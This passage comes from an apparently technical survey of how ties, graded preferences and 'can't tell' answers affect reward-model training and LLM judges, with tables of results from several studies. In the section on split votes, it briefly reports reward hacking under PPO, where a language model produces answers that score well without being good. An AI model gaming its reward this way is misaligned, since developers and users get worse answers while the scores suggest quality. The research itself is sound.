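A tie counts as half a vote for each side, so the average label equals the population's preference only if people who report a tie would split evenly when forced to choose. In the Rao-Kupper example, 73.1% of judges perceive A as better, but the average label is 0.683 because the judges who report a tie lean toward A. In such cases, a tie option reduces noise but adds bias. It may still help when there are few labels, but collecting more won't remove the bias.

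The assumption can fail in other ways too:

- Labelers may choose a tie to save effort or hide their ignorance, even on pairs where most informed people would prefer A.
- The labelers may not represent the population whose preferences the developer wants.
- Processing can change the average. HelpSteer3 publishes some two-to-one splits as ties. A soft label of 0.5 would ignore the split, which suggests a label of 0.67.

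Liu and colleagues propose telling labelers what each grade means in numbers, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This could make the labels more consistent, but labelers would have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

Their theory also implies a different view of what a reward gap should represent. Suppose forced choices between tied answers are coin flips, so that A gets 68.3% of all forced choices in the Rao-Kupper example. Liu, Ge and Zhu would call the resulting gap of 0.77 biased, because judges perceive a quality difference of 1. Under the population-preference view, 0.77 is correct because it predicts how people choose. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model, unlike a model of football results, only has to capture the overall trend in preferences and does not need to predict ties. That is fair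 if the developer wants to predict choices, but it doesn't justify half labels when people who report ties lean towards one answer.

### From ties to graded labels

Graded labels raise the same problem with more categories. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three common ways to use them:

- A margin m changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), so that stronger preferences require larger gaps.
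- A weight multiplies the ordinary loss, so that a strong preference counts as several weak ones.
- A soft label replaces the 1 in the ordinary loss with a number such as 0.85.

| Grade | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Gap at which the soft label stops pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Weakest | 0 | Not used | 0.65 | 0.62 |

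Only the soft labels set a target for the gap between the two responses' rewards. If labelers always favor A, training with a margin or a weight keeps widening the gap indefinitely, though by smaller and smaller amounts. With a soft label of 0.65, training narrows the gap once it exceeds 0.62.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without a theory of how labelers pick a grade. They instead extend the threshold idea with a model in which the judge perceives a noisy gap and a series of thresholds divides the possible gaps into grades. Training fits the thresholds and scores together. Agresti (1992) had shown in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* that this kind of model becomes Bradley-Terry with two grades and Rao-Kupper with three.

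Agresti's example shows why evenly spaced margins may be wrong. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one brand to a strong preference for the other. In the fitted model, a perceived gap of less than 0.37 in either direction meant no preference, a gap from 0.37 to 0.83 meant a mild one, a gap from 0.83 to 2.40 meant a moderate one, and a larger gap meant a strong one. The moderate grade was therefore more than three times as wide as the mild grade.

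Agresti also fitted a model that extends Davidson's approach. If the odds of a mild preference for one ribbon over another are 3.4 to 1 in this model, the odds of a moderate preference are the square of that (11.5 to 1), and the odds of a strong one are the cube (38.9 to 1). Both models fit the data about equally well, so several hundred comparisons were not enough to show which explanation of the grades was right.

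Liu and colleagues argue against threshold models partly because five or more grades would require a developer to tune several extra parameters. Learning the thresholds from data largely answers this objection, but the thresholds can then grow without limit unless training penalizes large ones. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already puts every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss.

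A more basic problem is that Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle grade to cover both answers that are about equal and cases where the labeler is unsure which is better. The loss pulls the gap into the central interval either way, but only a judgment that the answers are about equal is evidence that the gap is small.

### Predicting a variance as well as a score

An even split between labelers can mean that everyone finds two answers about equally good, or that people strongly disagree about them. A reward model with one score per answer has to represent both cases with a gap near zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore train a model that predicts a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each answer. They assume that the answer's value to a randomly chosen person follows a normal distribution with that mean and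 spread. The probability that a person prefers A is then

Φ((rA − rB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose the means differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people prefer A, and if both are 1.5, only 68% do. When labelers disagree about a pair, training can therefore increase the predicted spread and doesn't have to shrink the gap between the means.

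Preferences alone can't determine the mean and standard deviation of each answer's value, because doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding the same amount to every mean, leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this with two additional labels per answer, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The thresholds might correspond to "acceptable" and "good".

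Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 2, and 84% of people find an answer acceptable while 16% find it good. The answer's mean must then be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the figures were 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2. The training loss adds the errors on these threshold labels to the errors on the preferences, with a weight the developer chooses.

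Most preference datasets don't contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues create them by applying cutoffs to scores from another reward model, an LLM judge or human annotators. This makes the method cheaper but the spread harder to interpret. A single scorer gives each answer one score, which doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The predicted spread may then partly reflect how hard it is to guess that scorer's label.

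Predicting a variance also doesn't show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them made mistakes. The developer would want to respect differences in taste but correct mistakes.

### "Can't tell" is missing data

A tie is a judgment about the answers, whereas "can't tell" is statistically a missing judgment. Researchers usually leave "can't tell" comparisons out of the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robot clips.

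Coding an abstention as a tie can greatly shrink the reward gap that the model learns. Suppose 100 labelers compare two programs and 40 of them can't read the code. Of the other 60, 48 prefer A and 12 prefer B. If the developer leaves out the 40, A wins 80% of the verdicts and the estimated reward gap is 1.39. If the developer codes them as ties, each counting as half a win for each program, A's share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.75. If 80 labelers couldn't read the code and the rest still split four to one, the gap would fall to 0.24. The gap would therefore depend on who the developer hired, and it would be smallest on technical questions, where the fewest labelers can judge.

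Leaving out "can't tell" answers is safe only if the labelers who gave them would have split the same way as the others once they had the information they lacked, which often isn't true. Suppose program B has a hidden security flaw but confident, polished comments. Some labelers trust the comments and choose B. More careful ones suspect a problem, can't confirm it, and answer "can't tell". The remaining verdicts then favor B too strongly, and half labels would reduce this error but not remove it. An expert review of a random sample of the "can't tell" pairs would show whether the missing verdicts differ from the recorded ones.

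A half label is also wrong for answers that are good in different ways. Suppose a labeler can't rank A against B, still can't after a small improvement to A, but clearly prefers the improved A to the original. Half labels on the first two comparisons imply that all three answers deserve the same score, while the third comparison implies that the improved A deserves a higher score than the original. No set of scores can satisfy all three labels, so the trained model understates the improvement. Leaving out the first two comparisons avoids this, but the reward model will still give B a score relative to A that no labeler chose.

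## Do unclear labels make the learned reward better or worse?

Experiments support much of the theory. Training on a near-tie as if one answer had clearly won tends to make the model worse, and a loss that treats the pair as a tie mostly avoids this. Keeping ties has done more to reduce overconfidence than to help models pick the better answer. But in several experiments, software decided which pairs were ties, so their results are weak evidence about the ties that people report.

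Five of the studies below used pairs of answers, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) used pictures of digits.

| Study | Unclear cases | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Near-tied translations and summaries | A translation metric; the score gaps of a DPO model |
| Liu and colleagues | Ties and graded preferences | Simulation from an existing reward model |
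| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Ties in dialogue data | Two language models |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Graded preferences | People |
| Fang and colleagues | Split votes | Mostly people |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | "Unsure" answers about digits | People |

### Training on near-ties as wins

Chen and colleagues tested DPO on summarization and on translation from Chinese and French into English. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie, so near-ties made up half of the combined training data.

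Every pair in the summarization dataset already had a winner. The researchers trained a DPO model on the full dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as a near-tie. This gave about 14,000 near-ties, or 15% of the data.

Every near-tie still had a nominal winner, and ordinary DPO trained on it as a full win, as happens with close pairs under forced choice. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs lowered quality on all three tasks, and the best ordinary DPO model for each task was trained on clear pairs alone.

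Models trained on near-ties also stayed closer to the starting model, especially in translation. That alone does not explain their lower quality. The researchers varied β, the parameter that limits how far a model moves from the starting model, and the models trained on near-ties did worse at almost every distance.

The researchers then labeled the same near-ties as ties and used the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses. Quality returned to about the level of DPO on clear pairs, and the models still moved less from the starting point. The ties did not raise the best quality that training could reach, but they let the models reach it with smaller changes, which is useful when a developer wants to preserve the starting model's other abilities.

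The effect on score gaps was much larger. The next table covers 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 near-ties, all translated from Chinese and absent from the models' training data. The last two columns show how often a rule based on the Rao-Kupper formula classified each kind of pair correctly.

| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on near-ties | Clear pairs recognized | Near-ties recognized |
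|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, near-ties as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, near-ties as ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

A gap of 13 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability above 99.999%, so the model trained only on clear pairs was often almost certain about near-ties. Including near-ties in training reduced this overconfidence, even when they were labeled as wins. The labeled winners probably followed little pattern that the model could learn, so the updates in each direction largely canceled, as they would if the winners had been chosen by coin flips.

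The experiment has two limitations. It used BLEURT both to select the near-ties and to grade the final translations, so translations with similar BLEURT scores counted as tied even if a reader would notice a difference. It also didn't train any model on labels of 0.5, so although the results show that a tie-aware loss is better than treating near-ties as wins, they don't show that it is better than labeling near-ties 0.5.

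Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the two answers in each pair from Anthropic's dialogue dataset were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). People reported ties far more often in the ChatGPT memory study (18%), although they were judging different answers.

Since ties were so rare, the researchers built smaller training sets with different shares of them. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with the tie-aware Rao-Kupper loss. Either Llama or Qwen labeled the ties, and the other judged the two models' answers. The Rao-Kupper model won more often as the share of ties rose. When Llama labeled and Qwen judged, it won more than half of the comparisons once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, perhaps because Qwen labeled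 too many pairs as ties.

The tie-aware model had its clearest advantage when the training data contained only ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu conclude that ties improved the learned reward, but there is a simpler explanation. DPO starts with the trained model identical to its frozen copy, so every reward gap is zero. The tie loss is already at its minimum there, so training on ties alone should barely change the model. The comparison was therefore roughly between the original model and one trained on forced verdicts about near-ties, and the original performed better. This suggests that such verdicts can do harm, but it does not show that the model learned anything from the ties.

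They also tested their correction for forced-choice data, which assumes that labelers chose at random when two answers tied. On a very small model, it raised accuracy on test pairs from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama judged and 53.7% when Qwen did. The best setting assumed that labelers would call two equally good answers a tie two thirds of the time. The researchers picked that setting by its accuracy on the test set, which probably overstates the small model's gain. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so these results don't show whether the correction made the size of the score gaps more accurate.

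### How much detail do labels need?

Liu and colleagues compared labels with different amounts of detail on the same pairs of answers. They started with about 77,000 pairs with known winners. To estimate the probability that each answer was better, they used a strong reward model that had been trained on those pairs. The model was nearly certain about most pairs, but human grades in other datasets suggest much more doubt, so the researchers shrank its score gaps until the typical preferred answer had a 0.6 to 0.7 probability of being better.

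They then generated labels at four levels of detail and trained two small reward models on each. The table shows each level's label for a pair with a probability of 0.65, and the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs.

| Labels | Labels for a pair with probability 0.65 | Llama (1B) | Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | Always 0.65 | 81.9% | 87.0% |
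| Five levels | 0.5 or 0.8, equally often | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | Tie in 70% of cases, win in 30% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | Win in 65% of cases, loss in 35% | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a tie label raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three levels to the exact probability added only another one or two points. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, accuracy differed by less than a point across the four kinds of labels.

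The simulation probably overstates the gain from the tie label. Its binary labels often favor the weaker answer, but its three-level labels never do, because each is either a tie or a win for the stronger answer. Real labelers sometimes prefer the weaker answer even when they could report a tie. Shrinking the score gaps also made the binary labels much noisier than the dataset's original ones. The experiment therefore shows how much a tie option could help if labelers used it perfectly and often guessed when they didn't have it.

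In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs but replaced some of the clear pairs with ties, labeled 0.5. The loss in the table compares the trained model's probabilities with the scoring model's on held-out pairs and heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

| Share of ties | RewardBench accuracy, Llama | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma | Loss, Llama | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
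| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the training data contained only ties, the models learned nothing useful, because giving every answer the same score fits that data perfectly. When ties made up 0% to 75% of the data, accuracy on RewardBench went up in some cases and down in others. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset improved by up to two points.

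The loss improved far more. A model that gives every pair equal scores has a loss of 0.69. Without ties, both models had a higher loss than that, even though they picked the right answer in more than 92% of the held-out pairs. Their loss was high because they were too confident in the pairs they got wrong. Making a quarter of the data ties removed most of this overconfidence.

The training set with 75% ties contained only 8,192 clear pairs, yet it produced about the same accuracy as 32,768 clear pairs. Ties may be nearly as informative as clear verdicts, or 8,192 clear pairs may already have been enough, in which case dropping the ties would have barely reduced accuracy. Training on the 8,192 clear pairs alone would show which explanation is right, and would help developers with mixed datasets decide whether to keep the ties.

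### Training on people's own grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on people's grades, from −3 to 3, in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared their own losses, which learn the thresholds between grades, with margins, weights and soft labels that developers set by hand. Each figure in the next table is an average over the three language models and two datasets. RM-Bench is a second benchmark for reward models.

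| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, the same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Learned thresholds, separate for each direction | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Learned thresholds came first on average only when they were the same in both directions. That version had the best score in seven of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. Its average lead over the best hand-set method was one or two points, and each result came from a single random seed.

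Soft labels did worst, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two studies used soft labels differently. In the simulation, the labels matched the true preference probabilities on average. This study assigned each human grade a fixed number, such as 0.75, and nobody had checked that 75% of people preferred the answers with that grade. Soft labels may therefore help only when their values are roughly right.

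The experiment changed how the loss treated all seven grades, of which a tie was only one, so it can't show how much the ties contributed. Also, the ties in HelpSteer3 were split votes, not judgments that two answers were equal.

On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that ignored the strength of preferences ranked 433 pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for the model with learned thresholds. In the pairs it got wrong, the ordinary model scored the wrong answer higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. For the model with learned thresholds, this gap averaged 0.5 and was never more than about 2.5.

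Fewer mistakes are a real improvement, but the smaller leads are harder to interpret. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would shrink the average lead tenfold without changing any ranking. The new method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps its scores small. A fair comparison would put both models' scores on the same scale, for example by dividing each wrong lead by the typical gap on pairs the model ranks correctly.

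### Which kinds of noise do harm?

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted HelpSteer2's grades before training. In one test they moved a grade up or down one level at random, and in the other they replaced it with a random grade. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which was 84.3% with the original grades.

| Share of grades corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
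| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a grade by one level has a similar effect to using a format that doesn't fit the labeler's view. A slight preference becomes either a tie or a stronger preference for the same answer. A tie becomes a slight preference in a random direction, like a coin flip under forced choice. Moving every grade this way did no measurable harm.

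Replacing grades at random was much worse because it can reverse a strong preference. If 25% of grades are random, about 11% of clear preferences favor the wrong answer. Accuracy then fell by about four points on RewardBench but not on RM-Bench.

These results suggest that a forced guess does little damage if the labeler can mark the preference as slight and the loss accounts for that. The same guess may do more damage in a binary format, where it looks the same as a strong preference. But the researchers ran the noise tests only on their own method, so the results don't show whether an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would degrade more.

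The results also show how much accuracy can vary by chance. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher with every grade corrupted than with three quarters of them corrupted, and it is implausible that the extra corruption helped. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, even when averaged over several models.

### What happens on disputed pairs?

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score the answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagree on which is better as when they agree. Training on majority labels would explain this.

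The effect on a language model trained against those scores can be large. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41. If β is 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by 2.3. If the reward model instead scores A 2 points above B, training multiplies those odds by 55. The model then almost never writes B, even though 40% of people prefer it.

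A developer can avoid this by using the share of votes for each answer as a soft label. Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority-vote labels on datasets where several annotators judged each pair. The table shows results for two of the datasets, using reward models built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Brier score, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, is measured on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

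| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | Brier score on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Share of votes | 71.7% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Share of votes | 79.4% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.285 |

Soft labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench with one dataset and raised it with the other, but improved the Brier score with both. As in the experiments with ties, they mainly improved the models' confidence estimates. Even so, only one of the four models did better than always predicting 50%, so soft labels did not make these models well calibrated.

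Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model, and graded the results with a separate, stronger reward model. When each reward model just picked the best of several finished answers, soft and majority labels worked about equally well. When the language model was trained against the scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, quality fell rapidly with majority labels. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score well without being good.

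This is the most direct evidence here that overconfident labels can harm the final language model. Errors in the reward have only limited influence when picking from a fixed set of answers, while PPO can keep moving the model toward them. But the grader was another reward model, not people, and it may share some of the errors.

The study's new method, which predicts a mean and a spread for each answer, did better still. With MultiPref, its versions scored 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, and quality stayed stable during PPO. A model that predicted a mean and a spread from preferences alone was only about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and also deteriorated quickly under PPO.

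The improvement therefore came from the extra labels that a strong reward model or an LLM judge supplied for acceptable and good answers. Some or all of the gain may come from learning from a better judge rather than from representing disagreement. Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same extra labels would help separate these two effects.

The predicted spread can also affect which answer is chosen. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by a low quantile of the predicted distribution gave better results than choosing by a higher one. In a normal distribution, for example, the 25th percentile is about 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. By that measure, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.35, while one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.46, so the second is chosen despite its lower mean.

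This rule makes sense when a large spread reflects errors in the reward model. When the spread reflects different tastes, the rule favors answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love. A developer should decide whether that is desirable, because a higher average score from another reward model doesn't show whether it is.

### Can software stand in for an unsure person?

Pavlovic and colleagues provide a useful check on simulated uncertainty. They recruited 480 people to label handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image dataset and computer-made blends of two digits. For each image, participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers chose this format because survey respondents asked to select all options that apply tend to stop at the first plausible one.

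Each image received about six sets of answers. In one version of the soft labels, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes", so answering "yes" for 4 and "unsure" for 9 put two thirds of the weight on 4 and one third on 9. In the other version, both answers counted equally.

Relabeling also corrects mistakes, so comparing soft labels with the datasets' original labels would not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore added majority labels made from the same new answers. The next table shows accuracy on the MNIST images that received varied answers, about 40% of the sample. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the original label.

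| Training labels | Small network | Deeper network | LeNet, an image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 57.9% | 72.5% |
| Majority of new answers | 58.0% | 56.4% | 69.8% |
| Soft, "unsure" counts half | 58.9% | 60.2% | 73.7% |
| Soft, "unsure" counts fully | 57.1% | 61.0% | 74.7% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in five of the six comparisons, by up to five points. Changing the weight given to "unsure" made no consistent difference. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefits were better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs.

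These participants could all see the image, so their "unsure" answers gave information about the digit, unlike a "can't tell" answer from a labeler who lacks the knowledge to judge.

The blended images show the risk of using software to simulate human uncertainty. An image classifier originally labeled them. When people labeled the same images, the most common digit changed for about a third of the images. Networks learned the classifier's labels easily but failed to reproduce people's uncertainty.

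The test labels also determined which training method looked better. On the blended images that drew varied answers, LeNet matched the classifier's labels 88.0% of the time after training on those labels, and 59.4% after training on soft labels from people. Someone with only the classifier's labels would conclude that human uncertainty made the network much worse. The near-ties that BLEURT or a reward model selects could mislead in the same way, especially if the same software also grades the result.

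Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human-labeled ties as a limitation, as do Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues add that labeling instructions usually rule ties out, which may have made the available preference data look more like the Bradley-Terry model than people's real judgments do.

None of these six studies randomly assigned people to forced and unforced formats for the same pairs and then trained a reward model on each set of answers. Such an experiment should give both groups the same paid time, not the same number of pairs, since a tie option may make labeling faster. It would also need test pairs that people consider equal, because a benchmark where every pair has a winner can't measure how well a reward model identifies ties.

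## Do LLM judges use a tie or "cannot decide" option well?

LLM judges can recognize that two answers are equivalent, but they often don't use a tie or "cannot decide" option when they should. Depending on the prompt, they pick a winner when people see none or call a tie when people see a clear winner.

### Why tie rates vary so much

Search Arena is a public site where users compare two AI systems that answer using web search. In 5,103 single-question comparisons, users called 20.5% a tie between good answers and 11.4% a tie between bad ones. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to judge the same comparisons, and it called only 4.25% ties. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 also called a tie in about 9% of the comparisons that users called ties.

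The prompt probably explains part of this. It had an instruction to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, but none for two bad answers or two good answers with different content.

The researchers also tested a method that declares ties more often. GPT-4.1 lists the facts a good answer should contain and checks which of them each answer supports. Software then declares a tie if the two answers' scores differ by 0.07 or less. The table covers the 3,475 comparisons in which the user preferred one answer.

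| | GPT-4.1 as judge | Counting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 2,298 | 1,862 |
| Chose the other answer | 1,102 | 817 |
| Called a tie (approximate) | 75 | 800 |
| Agreement when it chose a winner | 68% | 70% |

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues correctly attribute the judge's extra reversals to how rarely it called ties, but the judge also agreed with users more often, and the two methods were about equally accurate when they chose a winner. Calling so few ties did more harm on the comparisons that users had called ties, where the judge nearly always picked a winner.

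The scoring method can matter even more than the prompt. In the GPT-5 experiment from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, scoring answers separately produced ties in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties in 3.9%. Direct comparison also led to better decisions, achieving 61.2% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random, compared with 21.1% for separate scoring.

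Equal scores were common partly because the judge used only about 20 different values on its scale from 0 to 100. If a judge rounds to the nearest five, for example, two answers that it would otherwise rate 83 and 87 both get 85, and software that needs a winner picks one at random. The judge has in effect abstained, although nobody intended it to, and the data don't show whether it preferred one answer.

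Rounding may not be the whole explanation. The paper argues this because forcing the scores onto a 20-level scale changed almost nothing, but the judge was already using about 20 values, so this test could not reveal much. Seeing two answers side by side may also help a judge detect differences it would miss when reading each alone.

### When a prompt creates ties

Designers often tell judges to ignore features that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as length or formatting. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) show in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that such instructions can also make a judge stop reporting real differences in quality. They built TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer usually has citation-like decoration, such as source titles, citation markers or a block of quoted evidence. The judge may choose either answer or a tie.

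| Type of pair | How the answers differ | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same content, but one has added citations | Correct |
| Soft difference | Same conclusion and main evidence, but the plain answer is slightly more specific | Calibrated, because people also mostly see a tie |
| Moderate difference | Same correct conclusion, but the cited answer leaves out a step in the reasoning | Destructive, because it hides a real difference |
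| Correctness conflict | One answer is wrong | A mistake |

In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers name Coahuila, Mexico, and give evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles.

Two people checked the 100 soft pairs and the 100 main moderate pairs without knowing which answer the researchers expected to win. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the moderate pairs, but in only one of the soft pairs. At least one of them called a tie in 96 of the soft pairs.

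Zhao and colleagues then tested five prompts, from the most permissive to the strictest:

- Level 0 asks which answer is better and allows a tie.
- Level 1 adds a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
- Level 2 tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
- Level 3 puts correctness first, then tells the judge to break ties by how complete the support is or how specific the reasoning is.
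- Level 4 requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct, even if one has better reasoning.

These prompts target a large bias toward cited answers. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons between equivalent answers to general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Source labels were an important trigger, since GPT-5.5 and Claude almost always chose against an answer padded with meaningless text but no source labels. With a strict prompt, all of these comparisons correctly ended in ties.

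On the soft pairs, the cited answer won 50.5% of GPT-5.5's comparisons at level 0, 24.5% of DeepSeek's and 10% of Claude's. All three rates fell to zero at level 1 and stayed there. The resulting ties did little harm, because people had mostly judged these pairs to be ties too.

Stricter prompts made the judges perform worse on the moderate pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge chose the more complete answer. Nearly all the rest were ties.

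| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

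The collapse at level 4 mostly shows that the judges followed instructions, because that prompt required them to call these pairs ties. Levels 2 and 3 are a fairer test. At level 3, the prompt told judges to prefer the answer with more complete support, yet Claude called 28.5% of the comparisons ties and Gemma 57%.

These ties fell on the pairs that people found close only slightly more often than chance would predict. At level 3, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs and DeepSeek on 33. People had also tied on only about five of each judge's tied pairs. Chance would have produced slightly fewer matches, since people tied on 9% of all the moderate pairs.

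The subject also mattered. On 50 pairs about financial reports, where the weaker answer skipped a step in a calculation, Claude still chose the better answer in 94% of comparisons at level 3, but DeepSeek did so in 46%. A prompt that preserves one judge's verdicts may therefore not preserve another's, and it may not work equally well on new material.

The usual checks could miss this problem. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose the correct one in at least 93% of the reported comparisons. A designer who tested a strict prompt only on equivalent answers and obvious errors would conclude that it had removed the bias without making the judges worse. Detecting the loss requires pairs that people have confirmed are moderately different.

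The mild warning at level 1 had the best balance on the soft and moderate pairs. With it, the cited answer never won on the soft pairs, and every judge still chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of the moderate comparisons. But the reported tests on equivalent answers compare only an ordinary prompt with a strict one, so they don't show whether a mild warning is enough when the answers are equivalent.

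### Recovering the lost differences

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the loss by splitting the task into two steps. First, a model converts both answers into records with the same fields: the conclusion, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, citation markers and formatting. The judge then compares the records without seeing the original answers.

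With this method, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons. The three commercial judges also called every comparison between equivalent answers a tie. The method therefore separated moderate pairs from equivalent ones, which neither the ordinary nor the strictest prompt did.

The method may not work as well elsewhere, because the researchers made the weaker answers by removing part of the support, and one field in the record is specifically for missing support. So the first step may have largely decided the verdict by identifying the planted flaw. A fairer test would use flaws that the record wasn't designed to capture. The method also costs five to six times as much as a single verdict, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

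### "None of the above" and "not enough information"

The judge prompts discussed so far offered a tie but no separate "cannot decide" option. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested similar options in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, but on logic problems rather than on grading answers. Software can check these problems, so the researchers knew exactly when a model should decline to choose.

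In one task, models saw several proposed ways to pair up agents, or assign houses to them, based on the agents' rankings. They had to select one that met a stated requirement, or "none of the above". One requirement was that no two agents should prefer each other to their assigned partners. When rankings contain ties, some strict versions of these requirements are impossible to meet.

| Model | Chose "none" when a valid solution was listed | Chose "none" when no listed solution was valid |
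|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 3% |

The models never used the option wrongly, but they all missed many cases that required it. They tended instead to choose a solution that met a weaker version of the requirement. A judge could similarly pick the better of two unacceptable answers when asked whether either is acceptable.

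Models can also overuse such an option. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues gave them 150 statements about which of two items a person prefers, covering 100 items. If the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. If no such chain connects two items, the question of which one the person prefers has no answer. The table shows accuracy with an open question and with a multiple-choice list that included "not enough information".

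| Model | Answerable, open question | Answerable, with the option | Unanswerable, open question | Unanswerable, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
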